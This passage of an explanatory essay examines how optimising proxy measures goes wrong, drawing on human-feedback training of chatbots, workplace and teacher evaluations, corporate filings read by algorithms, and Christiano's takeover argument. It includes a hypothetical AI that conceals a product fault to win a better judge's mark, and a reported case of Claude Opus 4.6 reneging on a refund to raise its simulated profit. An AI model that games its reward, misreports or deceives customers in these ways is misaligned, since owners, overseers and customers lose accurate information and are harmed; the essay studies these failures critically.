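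Using the assisted verdict as the reward can erode the benefit of the assistance. Suppose that people accept 48% of wrong programs, and that a critic exposes half of those, so the rate falls to 24%. Training will then favour errors that both the person and the critic miss, so the rate may rise again. The programming evaluators already had a powerful aid, since they could run the code, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed the three to five tests they wrote. Debate has the same problem, because each debater's reward depends on persuading the judge, so it helps only if the truth gives one side an advantage.

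A simpler aid is to ask raters to mark accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Separate marks made language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. A person who hasn't noticed an error will still give the answer a high mark for accuracy.

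### Where the gain stops

Human feedback has still been very useful. It is the most popular way to turn a model that predicts text into one that answers questions, and for much of what people ask there is no test to use instead. Even the signals criticised here contain information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the general reward model behind Chandna and colleagues' rise from 49% to 72% was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters favour length and bold text. Some of what voters like is also worth having, since a clear and friendly answer is easier to use than a terse one.

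It is much less certain how much a chatbot can be trained on this feedback before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues could plot where quality peaked because their gold judge was a model that could score any number of answers. None of the studies here did the same with people. These studies' results suggest that the amount of training isn't the only thing that matters. Similar training on the same kind of human votes left accuracy at chance when the story was missing and raised it by 23 points when the story was there. OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on a change in the balance between signals, which limiting the length of training wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

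A developer can look for the peak in quality by keeping some measure of quality out of the training and watching for the point where approval keeps rising but that measure does not. For reading questions, the developer can check responses against known answers. For a chatbot that people consult about their marriages and careers, OpenAI's closest equivalent in April 2025 was a few testers' sense that the model was slightly off.

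## Employees and teachers rated by people they can please

Many jobs produce little that an employer can count, so pay and promotion depend on someone's opinion. An employee who knows whose opinion matters can try to please that person as well as do the job. Economists worked out the consequences decades before there were chatbots that flatter their users, and field experiments have since tested parts of the theory.

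### Paying for substance and show together

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of multitask work describes an employee who divides effort between several tasks, when the employer can reward only what shows up in a performance measure. In a small version of it, the employee puts effort a into the substance of the job and effort b into impressing the rater. Each unit of substance is worth 1 to the employer and impressing is worth nothing, but the score rewards both:

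score = a + kb

Here k is how much a unit of impressing adds to the score compared with a unit of substance. The employee earns w per point, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, with a total cost of a²/2 + b²/2. They increase each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = w for substance and b = kw for impressing. A higher w therefore increases both kinds of effort.

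The employer has to make up for the cost of effort, or the employee will leave. The job's total value is therefore the substance minus the cost of both kinds of effort:

total value = w − (1 + k²)w²/2

If impressing the rater is as effective as doing the work (k = 1), this gives:

| Pay per point (w) | Substance | Impressing | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
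| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −0.31 |

Both the score and the substance rise all the way down the table. But beyond w = 0.5 the extra substance is worth less than the extra effort, half of which goes into show. In general the best incentive is w = 1/(1 + k²), and the job is then worth 1/(2(1 + k²)). The easier the rater is to impress, the weaker the incentive should be. If k is 2, the best w is only 0.2, and the job is worth 0.1 instead of 0.25.

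This version is optimistic because it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't make the other harder. Suppose instead that the employee's tiredness depends only on their total hours. Most people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage, and with no bonus at stake they may as well spend those hours on the substance of the job. Now the employer introduces a bonus. If an hour of impressing adds even slightly more to the score than an hour of substance, the employee will spend every hour impressing and none on substance.

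Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

### Influence and agreement

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the name "influence activities" to what employees do to sway the people who make decisions about them. Their 1988 paper distinguishes productive activities, such as extra work on tasks the evaluator is likely to notice, from unproductive ones, such as personal favours. They argued that an organisation might reasonably close some lines of communication with its managers, or change how it decides on promotions, just to discourage lobbying.

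An employee can also please a manager by agreeing with them. In a 1993 paper on "yes men", the economist Canice Prendergast showed that this can happen even when the manager isn't vain and wants the truth, because the manager has only their own opinion to check the employee's against.

Suppose a new product is equally likely to succeed or fail. An employee who researches the market reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, while the manager has a hunch that is right 60% of the time. The manager wants to reward careful research but can't observe it, so she pays a bonus when the employee's report matches her hunch. If the employee doesn't know the hunch, the bonus gives him some reason to do the research, because an honest report after research matches the hunch 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), compared with 50% for a guess.

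If the employee learns the manager's hunch, repeating it earns the bonus every time. The employee then has no reason to do the research, and the company gets a report that is right 60% of the time instead of 80%. Even if the employee has only a hint of the manager's view, following the hint when it disagrees with the research is the better choice for the employee, as long as such hints match the manager's view more than 56% of the time.

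The employer could reduce the bonus, but this would also weaken the incentive to do research. Keeping the manager's view private would solve the problem in the example, though that will be hard for a manager who discusses work with staff every day.

### Two supervisors, one of whom counts

Attempts to influence a rater are hard to study because people hide them, and because they can look like ordinary diligence or friendliness. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, overcame this difficulty with an experiment in the Chinese civil service. A national programme sends more than 30,000 graduates a year to work in rural townships as clerks, primary school teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Each graduate has two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and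 both assign work. Normally the graduate knows from the start which of the two will rate them. A good rating can lead to a permanent post, which most of them badly want.

The experiment covered all 3,785 graduates the programme employed in two provinces in September 2017. The researchers randomly chose which of each graduate's two supervisors would give the rating that counted. They told two-thirds of the graduates which supervisor they had chosen, and told the rest only that one of the two would be chosen at the end of the evaluation period. They didn't tell any supervisor which rating would count.

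The following June, both supervisors rated each graduate on a seven-point scale. Among graduates who had known whose rating counted, that supervisor's rating was on average 0.31 points higher than the other's, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among those who hadn't known, there was no detectable difference.

Since the supervisor was picked at random, the difference can't be explained by his already liking the graduate more. He might have become kinder on learning that the graduate's career depended on him, but about two-thirds of the supervisors in the first group said they learned of their role only after finishing the ratings, and the difference was almost the same for them. The graduates' colleagues seem to have noticed something. When they guessed which supervisor would be more positive, 57% of their guesses were for the one whose rating counted, although nobody had told them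 who that was, according to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers.

Much of what the graduates did to influence their evaluator was real work. Those who knew who would evaluate them were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from that person, and they reported improving more in the areas he considered important. His higher rating may therefore have accurately reflected what he saw. The harm was to work that mattered to the organisation but not particularly to him.

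The evidence of flattery is indirect. Graduates who knew who their evaluator was were 3 percentage points more likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Coming from the same county as the evaluator raised a graduate's rating by about 0.19 points, but only if the graduate knew who the evaluator was. Simple favouritism should have raised ratings whether or not the graduate knew, so de Janvry and colleagues think that coming from the same county made the evaluator easier to win over.

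### How much hiding the evaluator helped

The researchers also compared the two groups of graduates with each other:

| Outcome | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who didn't count | +0.22 |
| Rating by the supervisor who did | +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +116 yuan (6.2%) |
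| Chance of a permanent post | +1.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero |

Colleagues' ratings improved by about as much as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The graduates had little reason to try to please their colleagues, whose ratings did not affect promotion. But these ratings were still opinions, and they were generous. On average, 71% of colleagues placed the graduate in the top 10% of the organisation.

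Pay is a partial check on those opinions. Basic pay is fixed, so the difference in pay comes from bonuses. Some offices award these by their own criteria, but a nurse's bonus depends mainly on the number of night shifts, at about 20 yuan each. The nurses' extra pay is equivalent to nearly six more night shifts a month. This estimate comes from only 193 nurses, and its margin of error just includes zero. Nurses who work more nights also may not give better care.

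About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. Hiding the evaluator didn't affect how many dropped out, so the dropouts probably didn't cause the results.

The model in the paper explains why secrecy should help. A graduate divides a fixed amount of time between common work X, which both supervisors value, work xⱼ that only supervisor j assigns or sees, and flattery uⱼ aimed at supervisor j. The organisation wants X + x₁ + x₂, but supervisor j's rating is:

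rating by supervisor j = αX + xⱼ + uⱼ

If the graduate knows that supervisor 1's rating will count, an hour spent pleasing him has its full effect, and an hour spent pleasing supervisor 2 has none. If either rating might count, an hour spent pleasing one supervisor has half the expected effect. Common work keeps its full effect α because it raises both ratings, so the graduate shifts time from pleasing one supervisor to common work. Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random part of a rubric at each training step, similarly reduces the benefit of satisfying any one part.

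The remedy depends on the two supervisors valuing the same work but having to be influenced separately. *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that hiding the evaluator helped more when the two had similar views of good performance and assigned similar amounts of work, and when the graduate was risk-averse. If the same show of effort, such as staying late with nothing to do, impressed both supervisors, a graduate could influence both at once, and secrecy would do little. De Janvry and colleagues add that secrecy may not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge, since the organisation could choose that one.

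### Ratings of teachers and what students learn later

Universities commonly use students' ratings of their teachers when deciding whom to hire and promote. Students see far more of the teaching than any administrator does, but they judge it before they have had much chance to use what they learned.

Comparing teachers is usually difficult because good students may seek out good teachers. The United States Air Force Academy prevents this by assigning students to teachers at random in compulsory courses, and everyone taking a course sits the same exam. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from 2000 to 2007 to compare the academy's introductory calculus teachers. These teachers divided the marking by question, with one teacher grading every student's answer to the first question, another the second, and so on, so a lenient teacher couldn't do much to raise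 their own students' marks.

Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, again with randomly assigned teachers. This gave two measures of each calculus teacher's effect: how well their students did in calculus and how well the same students did in the later courses.

| Measures compared | Correlation between teachers' rankings |
|---|---|
| Students' ratings and results in calculus | 0.36 |
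| Students' ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Students tended to give higher ratings to teachers who produced good results in the current course and lower ratings to those who produced good results in later courses. This held even when students rated how much they had learned. The teacher with the worst effect on later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

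All the teachers had seen the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some prepared students closely for it while others taught the subject more broadly. This would fit the finding that students whose teachers had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better in later courses. But students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards.

The negative correlations look more precise than they are. A teacher one standard deviation better changed a student's mark by only about half a point out of a hundred. The −0.68 comes from rankings of estimated effects. The statistical model's direct estimate of how the two effects vary together implies a correlation of only about −0.15, and that estimate can't be distinguished from zero. A 2008 version of the study by Carrell and West covered a wider range of subjects and concluded, more mildly, that ratings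 are "poor predictors" of later achievement.

### Why a student might prefer the worse teacher

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed the students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. Across 230 classes, a teacher who was one standard deviation better at raising students' later grades had ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the rankings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got better grades in the current course had higher ratings.

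At Bocconi, unlike at the academy, teachers usually marked their own students' papers, so some of the good grades in the current course may reflect lenient marking. But the students gave their ratings before the exam, so they weren't simply rewarding a grade they had already received.

Braga and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which students rate a course by their satisfaction, defined as their grade minus how much they dislike the effort they put in. One teacher drills the class on exam questions, and everyone gets the grade G with no effort. The other teaches the subject properly, and grades depend on how hard students work. In the simplest case, a student of ability η who makes effort e gets the grade e, and the effort lowers their satisfaction by e²/(2η). The student's best choice is e = η, which gives a satisfaction of η/2.

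Bocconi marks exams out of 30. Suppose drilling gets every student 20. A student with an ability of 28 would get 28 with the demanding teacher, but a satisfaction of only 14 after subtracting the effort. The student therefore prefers the teacher who drills, despite getting a lower grade and learning less. Only students with an ability above 40 would prefer the demanding teacher. If drilling got students only 12, that threshold would fall to 24.

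Two other findings support the model. Ratings matched teachers' effects on later grades more closely in classes with more high-ability students, who find effort less burdensome. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected their mood.

Later grades are also a proxy. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, Braga and colleagues matched Bocconi's records with Italian tax data and found only a mild positive correlation between teachers' effects on students' grades and their effects on students' earnings. Earnings don't fully measure an education either, but the result shows that even a test taken years later can favour different teachers from those who most raise students' earnings.

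### The defence of student ratings

The main evidence for ratings comes from large courses in which several teachers each take a section and all the students sit the same exam. Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, combined 41 studies of 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between a teacher's overall rating and their students' achievement. The correlation was higher when an outsider marked the exams, so lenient marking by teachers is unlikely to explain it.

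Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, disputed this result. They found that large correlations came mostly from small studies, while large studies showed little or no correlation. This pattern would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. Their analysis of all the available studies found no significant relationship.

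This dispute is about learning measured by the exam at the end of the same course. The Air Force Academy's correlation of 0.36 on that measure is close to Cohen's. A positive correlation with that exam doesn't rebut the finding about later courses, which most universities can't check because their students choose what to take next. The evidence for a negative relationship comes from only two institutions, but the case that high ratings don't reliably identify the teachers who produce lasting learning is considerably stronger.

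Some people would reply that students' satisfaction matters in itself, especially at a private university, though Braga and colleagues doubt that many people see it as the main purpose of higher education. Students can still use ratings to report that a teacher is often late or can't be heard at the back of the room, since they don't need a later course to confirm these facts.

### Essays by applicants and the interviews that followed

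Employers also judge people before hiring them, and a later result can show which judge did better. For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (2025), Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools in Ghana. Applicants write six short essays, and graders use a rubric to mark each one from 1 to 5. Applicants who score at least 18 in total can attend a day of interviews, group exercises and mock teaching.

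Each of 697 applications was randomly assigned to be judged on marks from a person, from a person who could see the marks given by OpenAI's GPT-4, or from GPT-4 alone. The interview-day assessors were different people who didn't know how anyone had been selected.

GPT-4 did badly by the usual standard of agreement with human graders, giving the same mark as a person in only about a third of cases. But applicants graded by GPT-4 alone were later 84% more likely to receive a job offer than those graded by a person, and 73% more likely to be hired, an increase of about 11 percentage points. Human graders who could see GPT-4's marks did not significantly improve on those who couldn't. When their first mark differed from GPT-4's, they overrode GPT-4's mark more than 80% of the time.

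These figures don't show that GPT-4 was better at telling good applicants from weak ones. It gave higher marks in general, and the threshold was 18 regardless of who graded, so it let more people through. Across the whole experiment, 38% of those invited received an offer. Suppose human graders had invited 50 applicants out of 100 and GPT-4 had invited 90, both choosing at random. At that rate, the applicants invited by humans would have received 19 offers and those invited by GPT-4 would have received 34, about 80% more. A fairer test of judgement would set the thresholds so that each grader invited the same number of people.

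Letting more people through may still have helped this organisation. It leaves places unfilled when it can't find enough good candidates, so overly strict human graders may have left it with fewer teachers. Checking whether GPT-4 agreed with the graders would not have shown whether they were too strict.

Some applicants had used a language model to please the graders. A detection program classified about 45% of the essays as machine-written, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one of these. They were 11% longer than the other essays and much less likely to contain specific details, such as the applicant's university. Human graders at first gave them clearly higher marks, but grew suspicious as they read more applications, and the gap halved. The rubric didn't tell graders to penalise such essays, and GPT-4, which also graded the applications, never started to penalise them.

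It is hard to say whether the graders were right to be suspicious. Lowering the marks of applicants who rely on a language model improves the selection if those applicants make worse teachers, but otherwise it only penalises a writing method. The interview day is closer to the job than an essay is, because it includes a mock lesson, but it is still another panel's impression from a single day. A full comparison would need to track how the people hired perform in the classroom.

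### When an opinion improves on a count

Employers use subjective ratings despite these problems because the alternatives can be worse. In the Chinese programme, many teachers taught art, music or the youngest classes, which had no school-wide exams to rate them by. Nurses' night shifts are easy to count, but a clinic that promoted nurses only for working nights would give them no reason to take care with patients during the day.

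In a 1994 paper, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy argued for combining countable measures, such as sales or cases closed, with a supervisor's judgement. Countable measures often reward the wrong behaviour, and a supervisor who sees how an employee reached the number can correct for that.

The example at the beginning of this section shows how much such a correction might be worth. Let b now be effort that raises the count without helping anyone, such as closing complaints without resolving them. If this effort raises the count as much as real work does (k = 1), the job can be worth at most 0.25. If a supervisor notices half of it and deducts that half from the score, k falls to 0.5 and the job's maximum value rises to 0.4. The best incentive strength, w, also rises from 0.5 to 0.8. These figures assume that the employee can't win the supervisor over. If they can, part of the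 gain is lost.

Employees also have to trust the employer to pay a promised bonus when it depends on a supervisor's opinion. A court can check how many complaints someone closed, but not whether their supervisor honestly thought they deserved a bonus, so an employer could save money by pretending to be disappointed. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that employers keep such promises only when their reputation with employees is worth more than the money they would save. A better countable measure can make the promise less credible, because an employer who could base bonuses on that measure instead has less to lose by breaking it.

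## Organisations judged by their own reports

Shareholders can rarely watch a company work the way a supervisor can watch an employee, so they depend on documents that the company writes about itself. For example, a railway company that halves its spending on track maintenance will report higher profits this year, and the rails may not fail for a decade. If they hold, that may just be luck, and nobody will see how the railway would have done with full maintenance. The company's engineers record the condition of the track, and its managers decide how much of it to mention in the annual report.

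In the United States, public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Outside auditors check the accounts, but managers choose most of the words around them. Programs now read many of these reports before people do, and researchers have studied how the writing changed in response.

### Filings that programs read first

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, used the SEC's download records to estimate how many machines read each company's reports. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. They based a company's expected machine readership on downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or 78% of all downloads that year. Half of the ten heaviest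 downloaders were hedge funds that trade by algorithm, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) points out that download records identify neither the final reader nor any decision. Because a download doesn't prove that anyone used the report, Cao and colleagues tried two other measures. One was the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of information technology graduates in the states where the company's investors were based. Most investors chose their headquarters before AI mattered to them, so the second measure is unlikely to depend on how any particular company writes.

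Across 324,607 reports from 2004 to 2016, companies with more machine readers wrote reports that programs could process more easily, with tables that were simple to separate from the text and numbers that were simple to extract. A company whose machine downloads were one standard deviation higher scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on machine readability. Other downloads made no difference. These changes are harmless, because a clear table is useful whether its news is good or bad.

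### A list of negative words

Changes in wording are more worrying. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents. Researchers had often used a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. The new list became the leading one for programs that measure the tone of a report. In an average report, about 16 of every 1,000 words were on the list.

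After 2011, companies with many machine readers began to avoid these words. For each standard deviation of extra machine downloads, a company used about one fewer of them per 1,000 words than the earlier pattern would predict. Across all companies, the words that fell most in use included "restatement", "misstatement", "declined" and "late".

The date of the list supports the view that machine readers caused the change. The third of reports with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest followed parallel trends until 2011 and separated only afterwards. This counts against the possibility that companies with many machine readers, which tend to be larger, had always written differently. Managers also didn't cut their use of the Harvard dictionary's negative words, which they should have done if they had simply become more cheerful, though some may have replaced words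 on the new list with synonyms from the Harvard one. The year the list was published was also partly chance, since a finance paper takes about three years to reach publication, and often much longer or shorter.

The date is an imprecise cutoff, because the paper had been online since 2009, although few people cited it before 2011. The recovery from the financial crisis is a bigger problem. A recovering company has fewer restatements and restructurings to report, but it will write "liability" as often as before, so the comparison with the Harvard dictionary doesn't rule out the recovery as the explanation. Cao and colleagues got similar results when they accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, which are the most obvious kinds of bad news but not the only ones.

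A later change in technology gave a similar result. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for word order and context. Between 2016 and 2019, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced the share of sentences that a financial version of BERT classified as negative, compared with other companies.

Managers may also change how they speak. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues used software to rate managers' voices in 43,462 earnings calls. Managers of companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and, to a much smaller extent, more excited, after accounting for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on wording because there was no event like the 2011 publication that would allow a comparison of before and after.

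These results suggest that the tone of a report became a less reliable sign of a company's condition, though none of them shows that companies lied or were run worse. Cao and colleagues found that tone predicted share returns less well after 2011, which is consistent with Goodhart's law. But signals that predict returns often weaken once they are published anyway, because traders start to act on them.

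### Language models as readers

There is less evidence about how companies respond to today's language models. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* cites a 2026 study by Engel that links companies' choice of machine-readable tags to ownership by AI-equipped investors.

Other recent studies show that companies' writing has changed, but not that machine readers caused the change. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compares SEC filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. Passages about AI increased about sixfold, but those describing AI in actual use increased only threefold, falling from roughly one in four of the passages to one in seven. A reader who used the number of mentions to measure AI use would overestimate its growth. The other passages aren't necessarily empty, since a company may have good reason to describe its plans or warn of risks. But *The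 AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of British annual reports, cites an analysis of more than 30,000 American filings in which mentions of AI risk grew steeply while descriptions of what companies were doing about it remained generic.

A language model may also find a fact without giving it any weight. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) separates the ability to find a fact from the ability to use it, and warns that standard tests of reading comprehension don't detect the difference. If a model can answer a direct question about a lawsuit but ignores the lawsuit when it rates the company, managers could disclose the bad news in full without lowering the company's rating.

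Managers can also test a report before publishing it. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal accounts of companies already running drafts through algorithms. A company could have a language model write a hundred truthful drafts and file the one that another model scores highest, which would be best-of-n selection applied to its annual report.

### Repairing a valve or hiding the complaints

Suppose an AI runs a company that makes heat pumps. Each quarter it writes a report, another model marks it out of ten, and the mark is the AI's reward. The company normally earns £10 million a quarter, but customers have started to complain about a faulty valve.

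The AI could recall the pumps and replace the valves. This would cost £6 million now, and complaints would rise at first because the recall would prompt owners to check their pumps. Or it could spend £1 million on vouchers for angry customers, reclassify most complaints as "usage queries" and write a confident report. Customers would gradually leave, and profit would fall by £0.2 million more each quarter.

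| | Repair | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the first quarter | £4 million | £9 million |
| Complaints in the first report | 900 | 300 |
| Judge's mark for the first report | 4 | 8 |
| Profit in the last quarter of year five | £10 million | £6.2 million |
| Total profit over five years | £194 million | £161 million |

Concealment scores higher than repair after one quarter but lower after five years. The numbers are invented, but a sensible judge could give these marks, because it sees only the reports and the honest one contains all the bad news. Total profit from repair overtakes total profit from concealment in the eighth quarter. By then, training on quarterly marks would already have rewarded the AI for hiding the problem.

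The designer could wait five years before giving any reward, but luck would still affect the results. Suppose chance events cause each company's profit to vary independently each quarter, with a standard deviation of £5 million. Over 20 quarters, the difference in total profit between two companies would have a standard deviation of about £32 million, almost as large as the £33 million advantage of repair. The company that concealed the fault would still finish ahead about 15% of the time. A designer would need many companies and many years to learn which policy was better.

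### Counting profit instead

A simulation can run five years of a business in an afternoon and count the money exactly. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Its score depends on how much money it makes, so a well-written report about the business doesn't raise the score.

Profit would be a better reward than the judge's mark for the heat pump company, but only over a long enough period. After one quarter, concealment is ahead on profit too. Even over five years, concealment would earn the higher reward if training weighted each quarter's profit at only 80% of the previous quarter's.

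Profit also leaves out harm to other people. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running the vending business and told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which raised its score. A simulation that ends after a year also gives no credit for equipment in good condition or for customers who would have come back. And many organisations, such as public hospitals, don't exist to make a profit.

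Unlike profit in a simulation, which the simulator calculates, a real company's profit depends partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will claim compensation for a faulty valve. An AI running the company could lower that estimate and raise this year's profit without selling anything more. The auditors would then have to decide whether the estimate was reasonable, which is again a matter of opinion.

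### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends this problem from one company to a whole society. It contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or increasing wealth on paper, with the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime or increasing real control over resources. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

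Clarke, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, restates the argument in five steps:

1. Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than other goals.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, unless researchers find a way to make AI systems try to do what people actually want.
3. People will deploy AI systems across society to pursue measurable proxies, for example in business and law enforcement.
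4. They will give these systems more and more influence.
5. The proxies will eventually come apart from what people care about, and by then people will be unable to take the influence back.

The first two steps have the most support. The heat pump example shows why the first is plausible, and the experiments with learned judges show how training can widen the gap. The third has begun to happen in finance, where programs read company reports and trade on them. The last two are forecasts. Clarke notes that the original post doesn't make clear why people couldn't reverse the trend in time.

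Christiano has since given some reasons. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people had built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they would have no other options, and the system could stop them from undoing the changes. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. People there might not know that anything needed reversing.

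### Competition and audits

Competition can punish companies that only look good, as it does when the heat pump company loses customers. This works best when buyers soon find out what they have bought, as they do with a meal or a phone. But *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues that any competition towards an abstract goal has to rank the competitors by some proxy, which then becomes their target. Cao and colleagues' results give this some support. Companies about to raise a lot of money, and so competing for investors, cut negative words more than others did.

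Audits are a more direct check, and how well they work depends on who chooses the auditor. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

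An outside record of events can also help check what organisations report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sets out a method for comparing the AI risks that companies describe in their filings with 1,901 recorded AI incidents. A company can't improve its result just by writing more confidently. But the record contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

Employees often notice what auditors miss. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. An organisation run mostly by AI would have fewer employees who could do this, and if its AIs were copies of one model, they might all report a fraud or all fail to report it.

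### Penalties that arrive later

The prospect of a later penalty seems to restrain companies. Cao and colleagues found that the decline in negative words after 2011 was significantly smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits over misleading reports.

But penalties can take years to arrive. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle investigations into sales practices that went back to 2002.

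Some corporate fraud goes unpunished because it is never detected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They based this on the former clients of Arthur Andersen, who came under unusually close scrutiny after the auditing firm collapsed in 2002.

Suppose the designer of the heat pump AI takes back some of its reward whenever a concealed problem is discovered later. Concealment earned four more marks than repair. If a third of concealed problems are discovered, the penalty has to exceed 12 marks, on a ten-mark scale, for concealment to score worse than repair on average. A large enough penalty would work, but it would also reward the AI for hiding problems so well that fewer than a third were discovered.

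### Living with imperfect measures

Institutions have used bad measures for centuries and usually replaced them when the results became absurd. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his own diet, and its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again. After several more strange answers, he gave up on the method and ate a sensible diet.

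Businesses can also test their measures. Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, a forum discussion, suggests pushing a measure up for a few weeks to see whether the result that matters, such as free cash flow at Amazon, improves too. A retailer, for example, can check whether faster delivery increases sales. The method is much less useful when the result takes five years to appear, or when the system being tested also reports the result.

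AI could help people correct bad measures as well as exploit them. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as that done by social networks that maximise clicks. He therefore thought society was unlikely to remain between recovery and an almost complete loss of control.

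Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano gave his median expectation, which was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post describes what would happen if they didn't. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would notice in time. Dantzig noticed because he knew what a normal diet looked like and could read the whole menu. The owners of the heat pump company would have to find out about the valve from someone other than the AI that wrote the report.
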